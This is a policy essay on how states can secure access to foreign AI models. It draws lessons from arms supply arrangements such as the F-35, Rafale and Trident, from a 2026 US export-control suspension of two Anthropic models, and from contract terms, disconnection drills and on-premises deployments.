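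Spare parts for the F-35 come from a worldwide pool. The US government owns every part in it, including those stored at the main British base, until a buyer fits it to an aircraft. The pool has grown more slowly than the fleet. In 2024 British F-35s could fly at least one type of mission only about half as often as the ministry wanted, partly because Britain was short of parts and engineers. They met the target in April 2025, at the start of a long carrier deployment. Aircraft on operations get priority for parts, and the ministry had also packed extra spares, which left fewer for the aircraft at home.

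These shortages arose between close allies that were not in dispute. They are good evidence of how much the fleet depends on the pool, but not of how long the fleet would last without any deliveries.

### The supposed kill switch

In March 2025, after the United States paused aid to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether Washington could disable an ally's F-35s remotely. The Washington Times (2006) had already warned that the aircraft could be "switched off" without notice. An article on Lockheed Martin's website, *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*, traces the 2025 fear to what seems to have been an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

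The programme office replied that there was no kill switch (Breaking Defense, *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’*, 2025). Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that one was possible. The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft from outside and that Switzerland needed no consent to use them in its own defence.

No public evidence contradicts them. But the programme office speaks for the seller, and Belgium and Switzerland had already committed to the aircraft. A buyer without the source code would also struggle to rule out a hidden function, for the same reason that a state with only API access cannot rule out a backdoor. The better reason to doubt that a kill switch exists is that the United States hardly needs one. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that many of the aircraft's electronic components are sealed and must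 return to designated facilities for repair, and that mission data reaches the aircraft through an American-controlled network. Stacie Pettyjohn, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that without parts, maintenance and access to US networks, foreign F-35s would "quickly be hobbled".

In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, a partner in the F-35 programme, for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld aircraft that Turkey had already paid for. Turkish companies were making parts for every customer's F-35s at the time, and the programme replaced them with other suppliers.

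Nobody has tested how long a delivered F-35 fleet would last without American support. The closest precedent is Iran, which had received 79 American F-14 fighters when the 1979 revolution ended that support. Iran took parts from some of the aircraft, smuggled in other parts and learned to make some itself, and a few F-14s were still flying four decades later. An F-35 would probably do much worse, since it relies far more on software and current data. According to TWZ, more advanced weapons generally degrade faster without support.

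### Israel, India and Trident

Israel obtained better F-35 terms than any other buyer. It can operate the aircraft outside the American logistics network, install its own software and carry out the heaviest maintenance at home. Defense News' *Israel Seeks Greater Autonomy for F-35 Fighter Force* describes an Israeli command and communications system that runs on top of the aircraft's central software, like an app on a phone. Israel can therefore add functions without having the underlying code.

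Israel, the most independent foreign operator of the F-35, still needs foreign spare parts, and the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing lists Israel among the countries whose mission data work it supports. In April 2026 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, received an $11.4 million contract, paid for by Israel, to continue modifying the Israeli version's software, according to Chomsky's *Lockheed Martin awarded contract to advance software modifications for Israel's F-35I Adir*.

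India ordered 36 Rafale fighters from France in 2016. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article that does not quote the contract, says that France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French authorisation for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons. France did make a number of changes that India had requested before delivery. A buyer can get a lot of customisation this way, but it has to know what it wants when it signs, because later changes depend on the seller.

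A state can control the use of a weapon and still depend on its supplier for maintenance, as Britain does with its Trident nuclear missiles. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch, and British governments have always said that the crew needs no American code or permission. The submarines are British, and Britain builds its own warheads, with some American components. But the missiles come from a stock shared with the US Navy and go back to Kings Bay in Georgia for maintenance. The Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, concluded in 2014 that if the United States withdrew all cooperation, the British deterrent would probably last for months rather than years.

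| System | Can the buyer use it without permission? | Can it maintain it alone? | Can it modify it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British F-35 | Yes, under the agreement with the US | In part; spares come from the US-owned pool | It writes its own mission data, in Florida; new weapons wait for the programme office |
| Israeli F-35 | Yes, and outside the US logistics network | Heavy maintenance yes, spares no | It can add its own software on top |
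| Indian Rafale | Yes, as far as is publicly known | In part, with French parts | No, for any substantial change |
| British Trident | Yes | Submarines yes, missiles no | Warheads largely, missiles no |

### Formal assurances of supply

Arms buyers also have arrangements that cover many products. The weakest is the bilateral security-of-supply arrangement, which the US defence department had signed with eighteen countries by August 2024, when India joined. Each government may ask for its urgent orders to get priority at factories in the other's country, but the arrangements are not legally binding. In some partner countries, companies also sign a voluntary code of conduct promising to give American orders priority.

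Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can attach a priority rating to an order, which legally requires an American company to fill it before unrated orders. Orders rated DX come before those rated DO. A company that wilfully ignores a rating commits a crime. An ally can ask for its order to be rated but has no right to a rating, because the defence department decides whether granting one would serve US national defence.

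The European Union's defence procurement directive of 2009 works through the contract. Article 23 lets a buyer require bidders to:

- disclose any export controls that would restrict the buyer's use of the product
- commit to meeting extra demand in a crisis, on terms to be agreed
- report changes in their supply chain
- hand over the drawings, licences and instructions needed to make spare parts if they can no longer supply them

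These promises bind the supplier once they are in a contract. But the directive also bars buyers from requiring a bidder to obtain a promise from an EU government that would limit that government's freedom to refuse an export licence. A supplier can therefore keep all its promises and still deliver nothing because a government has refused the licence.

SAFE, a newer EU scheme that has lent money for joint arms purchases since 2025, sets a stricter condition for complex systems, including military AI. The contractor must be able to change the product's design without restrictions imposed by a country outside the scheme. This condition excludes most products with the source-code problem, so it helps only if another supplier exists.

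| Assurance | Does it bind in law? | What happens in a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral security-of-supply arrangement | No | The buyer asks for priority, and the other government may decline |
| US priority rating | Yes, on the American company | Rated orders go first, and the US government settles clashes between them |
| Supply terms under the EU directive | Yes, on the supplier, once in the contract | The buyer can enforce the contract, unless a government refuses the export licence |

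A customer without priority may have to wait for its weapons. Switzerland ordered five Patriot air-defence systems from the United States in 2022, and in July 2025 Washington told it that deliveries would be late because Ukraine needed the systems more. The standard terms of US government arms sales allow this, since they let Washington suspend or cancel a sale when the US national interest requires it.

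An old-fashioned way to protect supply is to stockpile spare parts. One British industry representative told Moore and colleagues that Switzerland had once bought 25 years of spares along with a foreign system, so that changes in American policy could not interrupt its supply. The account is second-hand, but stockpiling does not depend on anyone's goodwill after delivery.

### The pause of March 2025

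Ukraine's experience in March 2025 gives the clearest comparison between goods and services. On 3 March the United States paused military aid, including deliveries of equipment already on its way. By 5 March it had also stopped sharing intelligence. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian users' access to a government programme that distributed Maxar's images. The United States lifted the pause on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted its ceasefire proposal.

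The weapons already in Ukraine kept working, and eight days without deliveries made little difference to stocks. The intelligence and the images stopped as soon as Washington ordered it. Launchers that relied on American targeting data could still fire, but their crews had to find targets in other ways.

Ukraine had partial substitutes. France said it was supplying its own intelligence, and Ukraine already had access to radar images from the Finnish company ICEYE. But European governments had far fewer satellites than the United States, and none that matched the American satellites that detect missile launches. Only substitutes already in place helped, because nobody could have arranged new ones within a week.

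A ten-year security agreement the two countries signed in June 2024 did not prevent the pause. Ukraine had none of the supply arrangements described above, and much of what it lost was a gift, so its case does not directly show what a paying ally could expect. But paying customers have also lost access to satellite images. Gupta reports that in 2026 the American company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request, releasing them only case by case.

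### What a buyer of models could copy

A model behind an API is a service, like the satellite images, and it stops when the supplier cuts it off, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. A delivered aircraft degrades over months as its parts wear out and its data goes out of date. A copy of a model's weights lasts longer than either because it does not wear out, and the state needs spare parts only for the machines that run it.

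The copy becomes less useful over time, as an F-35 does without new mission data. It has no information about events after its training, and the state has to repair any flaws itself. Newer models also outperform it, which matters most in work such as cyber defence, where attackers may be using the newer models.

Open weights also give the buyer more freedom to make changes than the F-35 or the Rafale does. India cannot make substantial changes to the Rafale because it lacks the source code, but a state with open weights can fine-tune a model without the supplier's training program or data. An open-weight model therefore gives an importing state more operational sovereignty than any F-35 customer has, though the state still cannot build the next version. A sealed copy is closer to the British F-35 because the state can use it freely but has to ask the supplier for changes.

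Several terms from arms contracts would also work for AI models. A state could ask for a written right to use the model for any lawful purpose without case-by-case approval. Following Israel's example, it could insist on adding its own layer of instructions, filters and reference documents on top of the model. It could keep that layer on its own machines so that the layer can be moved to another model. The terms in Article 23 would need little change. The supplier would disclose which export controls apply, give notice of changes, and hand over what the state needs to carry on if the supplier stops. A guaranteed place in the queue would also be useful during a shortage of computing power.

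Gupta wants AI contracts to go further than arms sales by banning suppliers from withdrawing service during a conflict and requiring them to disclose any material change in a model's accuracy. The disclosure requirement addresses what she calls a soft kill switch, where a supplier slows a service down or quietly makes it worse. The identity tests described earlier could help a state enforce this requirement. The ban on withdrawing service has the same weakness as the Article 23 terms, since a government can overrule the company's promise.

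Getting such terms takes bargaining power, and Britain had an unusual amount. Its $2 billion bought a quarter of the votes on design and development. It had promised to buy 138 aircraft, more than any partner except the United States, and British companies make at least 15 per cent of every F-35 by value. Even so, it was refused the source code in 2009. Its bargaining position had been strongest in 2006, before it signed, and the defence writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says that by 2009 the Americans judged the partners to be committed.

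The threat to leave was also weak by then. Moore and colleagues asked interviewees whether American export rules made them question the value of joining US-led projects. On a scale where 10 meant strong agreement, company staff averaged 3.5 and officials 4.1, despite hours of complaints about the rules. Israel had invested no comparable sum in development, but the US government badly wanted it to buy the aircraft, and that may have mattered more than investment.

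No importing state makes 15 per cent of a frontier model, and few are large enough customers to influence its design. But states can replace an AI model more easily than a fighter jet. The defence analyst Justin Bronk estimates that Britain would need a decade to build a credible force without the F-35, whereas a ministry that has prepared can move its software to another company's model in weeks. A state therefore has some power over a supplier that wants its business, if it settles the terms before building its services around one model. It has much less power over the supplier's government, particularly if the only good alternatives come from the same country.

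## What stops access, and what promises against it are worth

A state can lose access to a foreign model in several ways, and it can prepare for some of them because they usually come with a warning.

| What ends access | Who decides | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement of a model | Supplier | Weeks or months |
| Price rise | Supplier, or the currency market | Until the contract expires, or none for exchange rates |
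| Change in supplier policy | Supplier | From none to a few weeks |
| Outage | Nobody | None, but past outages give a rough idea of the rate |
| Sanctions | Any government whose law the supplier must obey | Often months of tension, but no date |
| Order to the supplier | Supplier's government | Possibly none |

The retirement of a model is the easiest loss of access to foresee. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Notice is less certain in consumer products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and restored it for paying users only after complaints.

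A contract can fix a price, but most suppliers charge in dollars. When Egypt let its currency float in March 2024, anything priced in dollars became about 60 per cent more expensive in Egyptian pounds within a day. Leicht also warns in *Import Imperatives* that a supplier short of computing power might ration it, slowing service to foreign customers to keep chips for training or for customers at home. The foreign customer could not easily tell a real shortage from an invented one.

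Suppliers vary in how much notice they give before a policy change cuts off access. In 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their API access. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated, with immediate effect. Sanctions and government orders are even harder to predict, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic came with no public warning.

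### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were one model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong filters against cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found prompts that got past some of Fable's filters, and the US government learned of their report.

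At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

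*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. It later reported that every model it tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order denied attackers very little.

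On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos. Anthropic described the approved partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so the exemption did not help foreign hospitals or power companies.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick's letter said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

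*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts the suspension as 18 days. Users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and those requests went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. A ministry that had tested Fable before the suspension would have needed to test it again.

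The episode is strong evidence of how fast Washington can stop access. But few customers had probably come to depend on Fable in the three days before the order, so the episode reveals little about how much a stoppage would harm a state that had used a model for years.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The department had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

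The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for that concern. But a rule about military intelligence in listed countries does not readily explain cutting off a programmer in Toronto.

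Lawyers also doubted that the department could regulate remote use at all. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

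Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might answer. A customer who asks a model enough questions can train another model on the replies, which engineers call distillation. Commerce could argue that access therefore amounts to handing over the technology. The essay replies that export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. I find this comparison helpful but not decisive, 

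because companies distil rival models routinely.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking the dangerous answers, but blocking every answer would make sense only if the filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

He considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls. This is awkward for an importing state that wants the supplier to deliver a copy of the model, because the legal objections mainly protect customers who use a model remotely.

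No court decided whether the order was lawful, so the government can use the same argument again. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

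### American control since June

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the law required none. S&P Global (2026) reports that an ordinary licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Such a letter needs no formal approval from the State Department, whose job includes considering how allies will react.

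The government still has influence over releases. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration reportedly cleared a wider launch on 8 July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said the White House had begun deciding which organisations could use new models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. But Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process President Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June.

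Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this process is voluntary in name only. The think tank is critical of the administration, but Kessler's remark supports its view. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, says in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That month Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). An importing state can thus see that Washington may act again, but it cannot use the unpublished rules to judge when.

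### Earlier cut-offs

Customers of American software companies had lost access before. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is disputed who disconnected him and how, but the sanctions led to the loss of an account he used for work. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source product.

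Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, had a similar experience that July. The European Union sanctioned the company on 18 July, and Microsoft suspended its email and other services a few days later. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within about a week of suspending them, before the court ruled.

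An Indian company thus lost an American service because of European law. A company with offices and revenue in Europe has good reason to obey European sanctions everywhere, so an importing state should ask which governments can punish its supplier, as well as where the supplier has its headquarters.

Sanctions can also leave customers time to prepare. In October 2019 Adobe told customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts in about three weeks to comply with an American order. At the end of that period, it obtained a US licence to continue service. Those weeks would have let a customer download files and find another product, which nobody could do on the evening of 12 June.

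### What a service contract covers

Cloud companies often guarantee that a service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year. An 18-day suspension lasts 432 hours, about 49 times as long, and would reduce the year's availability to 95.1 per cent even if nothing else went wrong. Suppliers usually measure availability by the month, and over 30 days the guarantee allows only 43 minutes of downtime.

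The guarantee would probably not apply, however. Microsoft's standard service-level terms exclude failures caused by government action, and Amazon's cloud agreement excludes liability for those caused by government orders. Such clauses are ordinary, since few companies would promise to pay damages for obeying the law. A guarantee may also cover the service as a whole rather than a particular model. In June, for example, Anthropic's API was still running while two models were unavailable.

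Even when a guarantee applies, the usual remedy is a credit against the bill, which does not replace the lost service. Suppose a supplier credits a quarter of the monthly fee when availability falls below 99 per cent. A ministry that pays $100,000 a month for a model to process tax returns would receive $25,000, whether the service was down for eight hours or for most of the month.

A guarantee of this kind is a good guide to ordinary faults, but it does not account for political risk. If a state thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an 18-day (432-hour) suspension, the expected loss is 432 × 0.02, or about 8.6 hours a year. That is almost as much downtime as the guarantee allows for everything else. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is about 43 hours. Nobody knows the true probability, but a state that compares suppliers only by their advertised availability ignores what may be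 the larger risk.

Besides the terms borrowed from arms contracts, a state that is a large customer could ask the supplier to keep older models available for a fixed period and to report, within an hour if the law allows, any order affecting its service. It could also ask for compensation if a government order cuts off access. The supplier would charge for this insurance, and the state would receive money in place of access.

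### The trusted-partner idea

A promise from the supplier's government would bind the party that issues the orders. Representatives of several G7 countries sought something like this at the summit in Evian, France, which began three days after the cut-off. Over dinner with Lutnick, they raised a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that they argued allies with better cyber defences would also help the United States against China. Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* reports that the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, challenged anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

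The talks produced no right of access. G7 leaders did agree to share data and evaluations of AI models and to exchange information through their group of cyber experts (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). President Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks.

Allies next got a wider version of Anthropic's own programme. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that Project Glasswing was continuing after the controls ended, and that Anthropic had earlier planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The Commission was still negotiating for access in early July. An EU delegation was also in the United States to settle the scope of a future technology dialogue. Commerce kept the power to withdraw access from anyone, so a foreign organisation that joined the programme had no assurance of keeping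 the model.

### Who is bound by each promise

| Promise | Who is bound | Who could override it | What the buyer could observe in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Supplier | Its government, or another government whose sanctions it obeys | Exclusions, notice periods and remedies |
| Trusted-partner status | Nobody, unless a government puts it into law or an agreement | US government | Whether there are published criteria and a way to appeal |
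| Intergovernmental agreement | The governments that sign it | The same governments, often through a security exception | Exceptions, exit terms and conduct under earlier agreements |
| Company pledge | Supplier, in law only if a contract repeats the pledge | Courts and governments | Whether the pledge is in the contract, and the company's record |

Even an intergovernmental agreement, which looks like the strongest promise, may not secure access, because trade agreements commonly let a government take whatever action it considers necessary for its essential security. The June order cited national security, so it would easily fit such an exception. An agreement without the exception would be worth more, but it is hard to see why Washington would sign one. Many technology agreements are not binding at all. Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal as a non-binding memorandum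 in September 2025. Leicht thinks much of it pointed in the right direction but says it has stalled.

An agreement could still help by slowing down a decision to restrict access. If Washington had to consult a partner for five days before restricting a model already in use, the partner would have time to switch to a substitute. Washington would give up much less by agreeing to consult than by promising never to cut anyone off, and the partner could tell immediately whether it had done so.

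A company's pledge depends on its ability to resist its own government. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European services, but it would normally have to obey while the case continued, unless a judge suspended the order. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the conflict between Washington and the AI companies makes consistent commitments to Europe nearly impossible.

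### Practising a cut-off

A state cannot test whether another government will keep a promise next year, but it can test what would happen if the government broke it. A disconnection drill could work like this:

1. List every public service that uses the foreign model, including services that reach it through a contractor's software.
2. Decide how long each service could be without it. An emergency call centre may have minutes, while an archive could wait a month.
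3. Block the connection at the state's own network at an hour that the staff do not know. Block licence checks and partner clouds as well.
4. Move the work to the fallback, and time how long it takes before the service is running normally.
5. Leave the fallback running under the full workload, and compare a sample of its answers with those of the usual model.

The drill has to last long enough to reveal a backlog. Suppose a tax office receives 20,000 letters a day and its fallback can handle 12,000. After a one-day drill, 8,000 letters are waiting, which the staff may barely notice. After 18 days, 144,000 are waiting. If the office can handle 25,000 letters a day once the usual model returns, clearing the backlog takes another 29 days, because new letters keep arriving.

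The state should also vary what it cuts off:

| What the drill removes | What the state can still use | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| One model | The same supplier's other models | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| One supplier | Any other supplier | Nayara's loss of Microsoft services |
| Every supplier under one government | Suppliers elsewhere and models on the state's own machines | None yet for AI models |
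| Every foreign connection | Only models on the state's own machines | A war or a cut cable |

A ministry that had practised switching from Fable to Opus 4.8 would have had little trouble in June, but that preparation would be useless if an order covered all of Anthropic's models.

Drills have limits too. A ministry that practises alone will find plenty of spare capacity at its second supplier, but in a real cut-off thousands of other customers might switch to that supplier on the same afternoon. The state can reduce the risk of a shortage by reserving capacity in advance, and can test the reservation by using all of it during a drill.

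### Several suppliers under different governments

A second supplier is most useful if the same event is unlikely to stop both. Suppose a state estimates that one American supplier has about a 5 per cent chance of a long cut-off in a given year. An order covering all American companies accounts for 4 points of this, and problems specific to that supplier account for 1 point. Adding a second American supplier with the same risks lowers the chance of losing all access from 5 per cent to about 4 per cent. Instead adding a supplier under an unrelated government, with an independent 5 per cent risk, lowers it to 0.25 per cent.

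These probabilities are invented, but most reasonable changes to them would still leave a gap between the two results. The second supplier is hard to find. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both the American and Chinese governments as tightening their control over frontier models. Leicht suggests that allies keep a somewhat less capable developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback. He also wants states to own the software that connects a model to their services.

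Two suppliers may also have hidden connections. A European company that runs its model in an American cloud is exposed to American orders through its host. The state should trace each service to the company that owns the machines, then include that company in its drills. It also needs to repeat its tests for equal treatment on the second model.

### Leverage

Fallbacks make a cut-off less harmful, while leverage might prevent one. The Stanford memo's participants thought that mutual leverage mattered more than assurances for states that distrust Washington. The reasoning is that a government that breaks a promise about AI may lose only some goodwill, but if it needs the importing state's minerals or chip-making machines, it could also lose something it cannot quickly replace. The importing state can study this dependence in advance by finding out how much the supplying country buys, how large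 its stocks are and how long it would take to build a substitute.

Leverage did not protect the Netherlands's access in June 2026. The country makes lithography machines that American chip companies need, but the order cut off Dutch users along with everyone else. Leverage deters a government from targeting a country, but this order targeted a security flaw and affected allies incidentally. The officials who signed it also did not need approval from the departments most likely to worry about retaliation. The allies did not retaliate, and the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains and critical minerals, in the week before the controls ended. The controls were lifted after Anthropic made concessions, so the episode does not show what a threat from Europe would have achieved.

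Retaliation is also slow. Access to a model stops within hours, whereas a factory can keep using its machines and stocks for months after an embargo begins. An 18-day suspension would be over before most embargoes had much effect.

Some historical evidence supports the memo's warning that leverage may work only once. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan found other sources and reduced China's share of its supply from about 90 per cent to about 60. But the United States did much less to reduce its dependence, and in 2025 China used rare earths against it with considerable success. Leverage therefore weakens only if the other side pays for alternatives, which may take many years. A state that never carries out its threat gives the other side less reason to start paying for them.

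The same problem limits Washington. Each cut-off gives foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* warns that the restrictions damage trust in American AI. Rozenshtein says the government wanted a quick settlement in June partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole industry. A long suspension covering all allies seems unlikely because American companies would lose so much business.

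A supplier would lose very little by cutting off one small country, and a country like Kenya has little to threaten in return. Leicht recommends that states negotiate jointly, and a supplier would not want to lose a group of African governments that bought together. Joint buying might get them a better contract and price, but it would not stop an order from Washington, so each member would still need a fallback that it had tested under a full workload.

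## Running the model on national soil

A state that uses a second foreign supplier as a fallback can lose both in the same week. To be sure of keeping a model, a state has to run it on machines inside its own borders, and even then it may need the supplier for a licence, a key or a repair. Many products now promise national control over AI, but they differ greatly in how long they would keep working if the supplier withdrew.

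### What suppliers sell as sovereign

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey for a Stanford institute, covers the sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI. It concludes that these products often change the form of a state's dependence on the American companies without ending it. The conclusion is more credible because it goes against the interests of the institute's funders, which include four of the five companies. One of the researchers also advises Google.

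The simplest product is a region of the supplier's own cloud, in or near the customer's country. The supplier owns and runs the machines, and software controls keep the data within the border. Microsoft also lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud, so a customer can withdraw the key and leave Microsoft with unreadable data. This protects the customer's secrets but doesn't guarantee continued service, because the customer still cannot make Microsoft run a model. Microsoft has promised to fight suspension orders in court, as has AWS. Meinhardt and colleagues treat Microsoft's promise as an implicit admission that American law still reaches these clouds.

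OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments, belongs in much the same group. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 such initiatives by June 2026, about half of them tied to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Partner countries can adapt the models to local languages but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. A state that owns the data centre would at least keep the chips if it lost access to the models, and could load another model on them. But the data centre has to be built first, and OpenAI has shelved its British Stargate project.

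France has two partner-run clouds: Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini that uses Microsoft's technology, and S3NS, which Thales controls and which uses Google's. Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, plans a similar cloud for German public authorities with Microsoft's technology. The partner controls administrative access, which makes it harder for American authorities to demand data. AWS has built a separate European cloud that only EU residents operate, but it owns that cloud through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues consider the legal protection narrower than that of the partner-run clouds.

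Google, Microsoft and AWS also sell disconnected clouds, which run in a secure building with no link to the supplier's network and sometimes no internet connection. Most buyers are defence and security agencies. The Malaysian company DNeX operates such systems, and AWS has built infrastructure for British intelligence agencies. Many of these installations are classified, and Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated they are.

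A state can also download open weights and run them on its own machines, with no supplier involved.

### A day, a month and a year without the supplier

The table estimates what would happen under each arrangement if the supplier's government ordered the supplier to stop all service and support to a country. The estimates are based on how each arrangement works, not on tests.

| Arrangement | After a day | After a month | After a year |
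|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud region | The model has stopped | Still stopped, and any data without a copy elsewhere may be out of reach | The state has had to move everything |
| Partner-run cloud | The cloud probably runs, but a closed model stops if its licence does | The cloud has missed security updates | Software is badly out of date and some parts are hard to replace |
| Disconnected machine with a sealed model | The model runs | It runs if the licence and keys are still valid, but might not survive a restart | It runs only if the licence has no expiry date, with old software and old knowledge |
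| Open weights on state machines | The model runs | It runs, and state engineers patch the software | It runs if there are spare parts, and the state may have switched to a newer open model |

The partner-run cloud is the hardest to judge. An American order to Microsoft does not directly bind a French company. But American export rules can apply to American technology abroad, as they did to the companies that made Huawei's chips, and a partner that ignored them would risk sanctions itself. A cloud that no longer receives updates also becomes less secure over time, because attackers study Microsoft's monthly security updates to learn which flaws they repair, and the cloud would still have those flaws.

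A partner-run cloud protects data better than it protects access to a closed model. The state could reduce that weakness by having the partner also host an open-weight model, and by testing that model under a full workload.

### Sealed copies of closed models

A disconnected cloud may not include a frontier model, because suppliers are reluctant to put closed weights in a customer's building, where anyone who extracts the file has the product. Google has nevertheless sold its Gemini models for disconnected machines since 2025. OpenAI put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the same year, but for its own government. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada license somewhat less capable models to run on customers' own machines.

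Suppliers mostly negotiate licence terms in private. The terms important for continuity are whether the licence expires, whether the state may keep using the model if support ends, and who can issue a new key.

The key matters because of how a sealed copy typically works:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights and delivers the file.
2. When the machine starts, its chips produce an attestation.
3. A key server checks the attestation and sends the decryption key into protected memory.
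4. The model runs until the machine loses power, which erases the decrypted copy.

Every restart therefore needs the key again. If the key server is on the supplier's network, the model will keep running after a cut-off only until the next power failure. A key server in the state's building allows restarts, but a replacement chip may still need a certificate that only the supplier or chip maker can issue. The buyer should ask for a key server on its own premises and a stock of spare chips that the supplier has already approved.

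### Finding the remaining dependencies

A disconnection drill shows whether work can move to a fallback. To find out what a local installation still needs from abroad, engineers have to cut it off and then disturb it, because a machine that is already running can hide a dependency for months. The test could go like this:

1. Record every outside connection the installation attempts for a month. One that the supplier calls disconnected should attempt none.
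2. Cut the link, lock out the supplier's staff and run the normal workload for several weeks.
3. Restart everything. Some programs check their licence only when they start.
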